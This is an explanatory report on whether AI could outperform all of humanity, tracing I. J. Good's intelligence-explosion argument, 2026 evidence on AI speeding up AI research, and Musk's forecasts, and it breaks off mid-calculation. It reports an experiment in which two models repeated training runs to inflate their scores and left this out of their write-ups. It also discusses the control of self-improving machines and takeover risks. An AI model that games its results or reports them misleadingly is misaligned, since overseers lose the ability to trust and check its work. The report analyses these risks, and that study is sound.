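# Would a general AI be more intelligent than all of humanity, and should creating it be humanity's final achievement?

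## What is being compared, and what "final achievement" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as translating, planning, writing software or proving theorems. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. Since the 1960s, some researchers have expected a machine that would do all these jobs better than any person, and some people now expect one that would do them better than all people working together. Some also believe that building such a machine would be humanity's final achievement, the proper end point of human technology.

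Whether a machine is more intelligent than all of humanity is a question of fact, which is hard to state precisely but which tests could in principle answer. Whether people should want to build the machine, and regard it as the completion of their work, is a question of value. Getting from the first to the second takes an extra premise, usually that greater intelligence brings better morals. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this idea with Kantian traditions in ethics, which hold that a more rational being understands better what is moral and is better able to act on it. Anyone who argues that superior machines would be dangerous has to deny the premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), granted half of it, that a superior mind would do ethics better so far as ethics consists of reasoning. But a machine that knows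 what is right might still pursue something else. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible that a superior mind would have a single arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as it could.

So a person can accept the factual claim and still oppose the project. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about advanced AI, predicts that machines will substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones, and gives this as the reason for extreme danger. A person can also think that a machine wiser than all of humanity would be the noblest thing people could make, but doubt that anyone will ever make it.

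Much of the disagreement about value depends on *alignment*, which is how well an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. The makers may not intend what humanity does. Bostrom warned that they might build a machine that serves only themselves, which would be aligned with them but with hardly anyone else.

### General AI and superintelligence

A *general AI*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than one narrow task. Researchers disagree about how good the system has to be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires it to match a well-educated adult and tests this with ten groups of mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each worth ten percent of the score. This standard explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skill of all well-educated adults. *From AGI to ASI*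 (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

By either definition, a system that only just qualifies is equal to one person, which is far short of eight billion. Its abilities would be uneven, since Genewein and colleagues expect the first general AI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Still, "general" describes the range of a system's abilities, and to be more intelligent than all of humanity it would also need a very high level of ability.

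Some critics reject humans as a yardstick for AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class because people differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Both objections weaken the case for a sharp threshold for general AI. They matter less when AI is compared with all of humanity, because the comparison no longer depends on which individuals are chosen. But the objection about access to tools still applies, and it becomes more serious as more people are included.

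AI systems in December 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, written so that a computer can check every step. AI systems have also translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Some work at this level still takes very large amounts of computing. The abilities are also uneven. Genewein and colleagues write that AI systems still lack, among other things, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive settings. In October 2025, Hendrycks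 and colleagues measured the same unevenness in OpenAI's GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics, none for storing new long-term memories, and 57 percent overall, a total that is now out of date.

A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom used this definition to exclude Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he argued that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do much worse than individuals in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

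His standard of comparison was the best individual brains, though he added that a superintelligence might also do research better than all humans taken together. In this report, a *collectively superior AI* is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms all of humanity working together. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence between the best individual and all of humanity. Their system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. A team of that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, but it is still a tiny fraction of humanity.

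### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises them with chapter and page references.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster, like a lawyer of ordinary ability who reads a ten-thousand-page case file during a coffee break. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves when somebody adds members or organises them better. One example would be a hundred million competent laboratory workers who all know by noon what each of them found in the morning. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Neither a chimpanzee with a thousand years nor a group of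 a thousand chimpanzees would arrive at calculus.

The EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, which follows Bostrom's book, defines the collective form as a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's firms, governments and sciences count as current systems, so a company of a thousand engineers does not qualify, even though it can design an aircraft that no single engineer could. Bostrom deliberately tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century. He observed that humanity's collective intelligence has grown so much that its present level might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

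This leaves a gap in the scheme, because the fast lawyer only has to far outperform individual minds and could do that while being less capable than the legal profession as a whole. Bostrom would reply that the gap closes with time, since he thought each form could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly do the same tasks. That may be right in the long run, but it leaves open how the first such system would compare with humanity when it appears.

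### What "the whole of humanity" can mean

*Collective intelligence* is the ability of a group, as a group, to solve problems. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, turns this into a condition that one can check. Let fᵢ be what member i achieves alone, let g be what the group achieves, and let I stand for the way the members interact. The group shows collective intelligence when

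g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

that is, when its result beats the best that any member manages alone. Numbers by themselves do not help. If the members never read one another's work, a society of a million is just a million separate agents.

Measuring the same thing in people has proved difficult. The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single factor accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the differences in performance among 192 small groups across varied tasks. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review later work in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. Some studies replicated the result, but a reanalysis found that the factor explained little, and other studies found two or three factors instead of one. Psychologists do not agree on how to score even small groups, so we should not expect a ready-made score for humanity. We can,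 however, specify what we mean by "humanity", which has at least four possible meanings here.

Humanity's intelligence could mean the sum of individual minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today" (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). That ratio makes sense only if people's intelligence can be added together. A milder version pools separate judgements, for instance by averaging many people's guesses. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes this "wisdom of crowds" from what a group achieves when its members respond to one another.

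Another is a perfectly coordinated humanity, in which the right people work on the right parts of a problem and nobody hoards results or repeats a colleague's work. Genewein and colleagues describe something close to this, the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's test for superintelligence is whether an AI can beat eight billion people working together for a year. No such humanity has ever existed, so any claim that an AI has beaten it rests on an estimate.

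Humanity as it is actually organised would be easier to surpass, because budgets, borders, trade secrets and committees hold it back. According to the reading-group notes, companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. Anyone can inspect the record of humanity in this sense, and an AI that solved a problem on which a research field had been stuck for decades would have outperformed a real part of it.

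Finally, the comparison could include humanity's accumulated record, meaning everything people have written down and every tool they have built. Genewein and colleagues point out that better tools make people more capable, which keeps raising the standard an AI has to beat. In the extreme case, humans could match any AI by building an equally good one and using it. To avoid this problem, they give their imaginary experts only the technology and knowledge of 2010. The record also helps AI, because today's systems learned most of what they know from it.

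A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose an AI thinks exactly as well as a competent person but a thousand times as fast, and the task is to check a million pages for errors, which takes a person one hour per page. The AI needs a thousand hours, about six weeks, while a perfectly coordinated humanity can give one page each to a million people and finish in an hour. Now suppose the task is a chain of a thousand deductions, each of which takes a person an hour and can't begin until the previous one is finished. The AI finishes in one hour, but humanity needs a thousand hours because adding people doesn't speed up the work.

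The other readings give different results. If humanity's intelligence is the sum of its individual minds, the AI should lose both contests by eight million to one, which is the wrong prediction for the chain of deductions. Against humanity as it is organised, the AI may well win the page-checking too, since somebody has to find, instruct and pay a million readers, and that could easily take longer than six weeks. If a mathematician has already published the chain, anyone who can look it up can beat an AI that starts from nothing. The AI can also be copied easily where there is hardware to run it, and a thousand copies would finish the pages in an hour, as fast as the million readers.

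Whether a problem can be split into parts also matters for groups of AI systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and the same amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of a task. Because the total computing was fixed, each added agent left less for the others, whereas a human group that recruits a member gains another brain. The losses therefore show how much coordination can reduce performance, but not how well a larger group with more computing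 could do.

### What "final achievement" can mean

"Final achievement" is at least as ambiguous as "humanity". In its most modest sense, it means the last invention people *need* to make, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. This is a prediction, and its truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. It does not imply that people would stop inventing, just as they did not stop playing chess after Deep Blue. Genewein and colleagues describe a condition close to this sense, "human obsolescence", in which the AI alone performs virtually as well as the AI together with a large group of humans. They add that people would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

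"Final achievement" may also mean the last thing humans ever achieve. That, too, is mostly a prediction, and it could come true in different ways. People might be dead or no longer in charge of anything, or they might live comfortably in a world where a machine could do whatever they attempt sooner and better. Whether their efforts in such a world would still count as achievements is partly a value judgment about what deserves to be called an achievement.

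Calling the machine humanity's *highest* achievement is a value judgement, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about the size of its effects. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the view that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". Importance in this sense measures consequences, good and bad together, so an asteroid strike could also be a very big event. Calling an achievement the highest requires a scale for judging the worth of those consequences.

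In the remaining sense, the final achievement is a handover, or *succession*, in which control over the future passes from humans to AI. A *successionist* thinks that this would be good or that people should welcome it. Succession only describes the change, so the successionist is adding a value judgement, which may depend heavily on whether the successors have any inner life. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open whether such a system would be conscious, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, though he allowed that the answer might matter greatly for moral questions.

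These senses depend on the factual claim to different degrees. To be the last invention people need, the machine has to outdo humanity, as it is actually organised and with all its tools, across all of research and engineering. A handover requires much less, because people could give up control, gradually or all at once, to systems that would do worse than a well-coordinated humanity at almost everything.

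## I. J. Good's last invention, 1962 to 1965

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later taught statistics at Virginia Tech. His idea of a last invention comes from two texts, the short essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and the far better known paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to Good's own note, reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The famous argument is in the paper, but the essay comes closer to a claim about humanity as a whole.

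### The argument of 1965

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes the few lines that contain the argument. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
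4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 relies on the fact that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If the machine is better at design than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. Without that fact, a machine might be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to improve on itself.

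The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for only double the price.

The condition in step 5 is often omitted. The quotation site organism.earth, for example, prints the sentence with a full stop after "ever make", which makes the claim unconditional. The condition is demanding because, in Good's account, the machine itself would have to tell its builders how to control it, so they would have to trust its advice before they had it under control. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the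 extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In today's terms, step 5 holds only if somebody has solved alignment, at least well enough to get honest answers from the machine.

Good opened the 1965 paper with a different claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." None of the five steps supports it. In Barrat's reading, Good thought people could survive the nuclear arms race, pollution and war only with the help of better thinking than their own. The claim is about the state of the world in the early 1960s, and without it the argument gives no reason to build the machine.

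Good compares the machine with "any man", not with all of humanity. The machine must outdo the best chess player at chess and the best physicist at physics, but it could do so and still do worse than a laboratory, a firm or a whole profession. This undermines step 3 as well, because thousands of people design a modern computer's chips, the equipment that makes them and the software that runs on them. A machine that designs better than any one engineer might design worse than the industry that built it. It could not then improve on itself, and the explosion would not start. The AI researcher François Chollet later made a broader objection based on the social character of intelligence. One could repair the argument by requiring in step 1 that the machine surpass whatever people can do together. But then the machine is superior to humanity as a whole by definition, and the explosion no longer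 explains how it became so.

### One machine or several

In his 1962 essay, Good expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one at the level of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists might have only a minor role.

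So far the comparison is between a machine and individual scientists, but Good thought it would be economical for the machines to communicate so that they could act as one. Human committees have to work through speech, which is slow. He left the machines to work out how to communicate and presumed they would form a hierarchy. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

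This answers much of the objection. A laboratory outdoes its best member by dividing work and pooling results, and Good's machines could do both while losing less time. The comparison is then between an organisation of machines and an organisation of people, as it would have to be for a collectively superior AI. But Good compared his machines with committees, not with all of humanity, and he did not estimate how many machines it would take to surpass humanity. Faster communication also helps a group only where communication limits its performance. The AI agents that Kim and colleagues tested do not need speech, yet teams of them did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next.

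In a note to the essay, Good raised the possibility that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might face insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why people as a whole are not much more intelligent. He seems to have meant people in general, not nations acting together, because the explanations he preferred concern individual bodies: a neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise, and a bigger head would make a person top-heavy. Still, the comparison with businesses and countries applies to his own proposal. If a tightly linked group of machines counts as one machine, that machine may be too large to organise. The only advantage Good gave it over a large organisation of people was faster communication, which may not be enough.

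Good wanted there to be eventually only one of these machines, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this "a possible route to world government" but did not explain why the two owners would allow it. He also saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

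Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) transcribes Good's cost estimate as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based this high figure on some ten billion neurons in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He added that he might have overestimated, since electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

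Good's predicted date was wrong, and he gave several others. In 1959 he had guessed twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but in 1962 he described what would happen if it did. Machines would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate languages and write uninspired poetry, but an intelligence explosion would have to come from specially bred human geniuses.

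### The explosion step and the evidence of 2026

Good's missed dates tell us little about step 4, which concerns what happens once a capable machine exists. He inferred the explosion from the fact that each machine could design a better one, and that is not enough. Suppose that the first improvement takes a time T, that each new generation of machines makes research s times as fast, and that each further improvement takes h times as much work as the one before. All the improvements together then take

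T + T(h/s) + T(h/s)² + T(h/s)³ + …

If h is smaller than s, this sum is finite. Suppose T is one year, research speed doubles with each step, and the improvements stay equally hard. The steps then take a year, six months, three months and so on, and the endless series would fit into two years if physical limits didn't cut it short. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, every step takes a year and progress is steady. If each takes three times as much, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though every machine designs a better one. So the explosion depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

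People who still do part of the work can also limit its speed. If machines do four fifths of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes five times as fast, and better machines cannot speed it up further. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

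AI companies now use AI in their own research, so researchers can look for the feedback directly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR then studied the question for eleven weeks, using internal performance data and interviews with about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it.

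These numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

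The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models, by rewarding good results, to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models show one speed-up of about the same size, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain later. A single doubling followed by a constant pace would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires a pace that keeps rising.

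METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that full self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that h will stay below s.

OpenAI's data show a much sharper break. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

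This might be what the start of an explosion looks like, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Better prediction also need not mean better research. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two broader indices of capability show no such break, according to a METR note of December 5 that the Swedish site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use additional output.

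Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that progress in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, had helped produce the company's recent jump in capability and its faster releases, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 in *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026). He is well placed to know, but his statement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

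An intelligence explosion would also need machines that invent new methods, not just ones that do familiar work faster. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to develop a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with those of a recent human method, unknown to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human paper and still did not fully solve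 the task, so carrying out an idea is an obstacle as well as having one.

One invention is a small sample, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Research judgement has improved too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, where Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These results most likely mean that AI already speeds up the engineering considerably, while people still supply most of the new training methods. Step 3 is partly coming true. Step 4 may follow, but these measurements don't establish how fast the research gets harder.

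### What "need" leaves open

Suppose that the explosion does come and that the machine is docile. People then *need* not invent anything more, but they may carry on all the same, because they distrust the machine's designs, like the work, or forbid the machine to do some kinds of it. (What people would do with their time in such a world is a question that Bostrom later took up at length.)

Good's conclusion also does not show that anyone should build the machine. That depends on the machine's benefits and risks, which the five steps do not cover. Good needed his opening claim about survival to make that case. If humanity will die out without the machine, people have a very strong reason to build it. But this gives little support to the view that the machine would be humanity's crowning achievement, because people can build something in order to survive without thinking it is humanity's purpose.

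Developers do not treat the docility condition as settled. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about alignment makes it necessary to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kavukcuoglu likewise said that Google would not give up human supervision completely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

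Good's condition requires a machine that tells its makers the truth, and the Epoch experiment gives some reason to doubt that one would. When the two models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, yet Fable 5's write-up mentioned them only in passing and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Human researchers found the problem because they could still check the work, but after an intelligence explosion they would be checking the work of a machine that far surpassed them.

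### Good's change of mind

In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant and close friend. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it "during the Cold War", and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

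Barrat presents this as a surprising turnabout, and Good did reverse his claim about survival. But he had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. He seems to have lost confidence in people's ability to avoid it. In 1962 he could imagine the American and Russian machines joining up under the United Nations, whereas in 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to push everyone forward. Good does not retract the idea of an intelligence explosion in the passage Barrat quotes. With "extinction" in the opening sentence, the explosion becomes a reason not to build the machine, though Good did not expect people to act on it.

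## Elon Musk's forecast for 2030 and how it could be tested

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, compares AI with all of humanity together, rather than with the cleverest individual as Good did, and he gives a date. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he told Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that an AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, and would arrive no later than 2027. He then predicted that "probably by 2030 or 2031" AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

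Musk's only argument for these dates was the speed of recent progress, and in the same answer he said that he didn't know what would happen in ten years. He also has a commercial interest, since his company SpaceX now owns the AI company xAI. His closing advice to the audience, that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", is a poor rule for predicting dates.

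Musk did not call such an AI humanity's final achievement. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, reports that Musk thinks intelligent life beyond Earth is very unlikely, and at Davos he said his companies aim to give civilisation a great future and spread consciousness to other planets. AI would help with that. But he also expected that, if things go well, there would be so many robots that people would run out of things to ask them for. When Fink asked what would then become of human purpose, Musk replied that people can't have both work that has to be done and abundance for all. A future without necessary work is close to Good's idea of a last invention.

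### Musk's earlier dates

Musk has made such forecasts for years. He told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted dates for both claims on X, and he revised them there that December.

| When Musk spoke | AI smarter than any one human | AI smarter than all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | by mid-2025 | no date |
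| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024 | end of 2025 | perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

In March 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human in about a year and smarter than all humans combined in five years. In January 2026, he predicted the same intervals again. This is a reason to doubt his dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that such AI is coming. AI improved enormously between the two forecasts, and someone who was right about what was coming but always a few years early would have the same record.

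Whether the claim about individuals has come true by December 2026 depends on what "smarter than any human" means. AI has for some time known more about more subjects than any one person, but it does not yet beat the best person in every field, although it has solved mathematical problems that had defeated everyone who tried them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers a much weaker standard: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The strict version of Musk's claim will therefore almost certainly not come true by the end of 2026, though his later deadline is still a year away.

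The claim about all of humanity is harder to judge, because Musk did not say how to measure it. One could compare the computing power of machines and brains, the hours of work each can supply, or the results of a contest between them. These methods give very different answers even for today's AI systems.

### Computing power

Kurzweil's forecast of a machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than humanity's, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), came from a calculation of this kind. He started from small parts of the nervous system that engineers had managed to imitate, such as the retina, and scaled them up to the whole brain. This gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He took the highest figure to be cautious, and rounded the number of people up to ten billion:

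10¹⁶ calculations per second × 10¹⁰ people = 10²⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil expected the computers built in a single year to reach this total by the early 2030s, about when Musk expects AI to overtake humanity. Kurzweil thought that by the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would buy a billion times as much computing power as a thousand dollars, hence the factor of a billion.

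Redoing the sum for today requires the number of AI chips now running, usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, only 12 to 16 million were probably running. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found somewhat slower growth of 2.6 times. Applying these growth rates to 16 million gives 42 to 48 million today, so 45 million is a reasonable estimate, though it may be high.

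According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The world's AI chips together can therefore perform

45 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 9 × 10²² operations per second

This equals nine million brains at Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second per brain, or about one nine-hundredth of humanity. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the computing power of the brain, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The chips would then equal 90 million brains, about one ninetieth of humanity. But Carlsmith gave a wide range and thought it unlikely, though possible, that the true requirement exceeds 10²¹. At 10²¹, all the world's AI chips would equal 90 brains.

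If the total keeps tripling every year, machines would match humanity around the start of 2031 using Carlsmith's central figure, in 2033 using Kurzweil's, and in the 2040s using the figure of 10²¹. Musk's date is therefore not absurd on this measure, but it requires the tripling to last, and there are two obstacles to that.

One is money. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to a trillion dollars a year, almost one percent of world output. Kurzweil expected spending to reach that level in the 2040s, though he also expected a trillion dollars to buy far more by then than it does now. The largest buyers have increased their spending by about 70 percent a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about eight trillion dollars a year, but Epoch AI warns that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026.

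The other is electricity, which Musk called the limiting factor at Davos. He said that chip production was growing exponentially while the power supply grew by a few percent a year, and that the industry might soon make more chips than it could turn on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Even with Carlsmith's lower figure for the brain, matching humanity takes about four billion H100s, which would need 4,400 gigawatts at that rate. Chips are becoming more efficient, and OpenAI's computing has roughly quadrupled each year while its power capacity tripled. If that continued for five more years, the requirement would fall to around 1,100 gigawatts, still more than twice the 500 gigawatts that Musk gives as average US electricity use. His solution is to put data centres in orbit,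 where sunlight is constant, and he expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within three years.

A comparison of computing power also leaves out most of what people mean by "smarter". It adds up separate human brains, ignoring what people know and how they work together, and it counts a chip's full capacity whatever program the chip runs. Carlsmith's proviso about the right software matters a great deal here, because nobody knows how close present software is to making good use of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

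### Hours of work

Counting AI agents avoids the guess about the brain. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the industry could run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model that does work on a computer. They first estimated how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of this component limits chip production. Then they multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip can run.

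An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people who each work 40. Li and Bye conclude that the hardware could supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's best models. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents at once if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that is cheaper to run. Those agents would work as many hours as eight billion full-time employees, which is roughly the world's population.

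Those figures include chips that nobody has built yet. The answer is lower for the 45 million H100-equivalents of December 2026, and it depends heavily on the age of the chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which Nvidia's recent GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and its older H200 ran 1.4. The H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, and a GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100 on paper. Most of the GB300's advantage must therefore come from something other than raw speed, such as its larger memory and faster links between chips.

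Treat the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running a year ago as H200s, and the 29 million added since then as GB300s:

- older chips: 16 million × 1.4 ≈ 22 million agents
- newer chips: (29 million ÷ 2.5) × 57.5 ≈ 670 million agents
- hours supplied: 690 million agents × 4.2 ≈ 2.9 billion full-time workers

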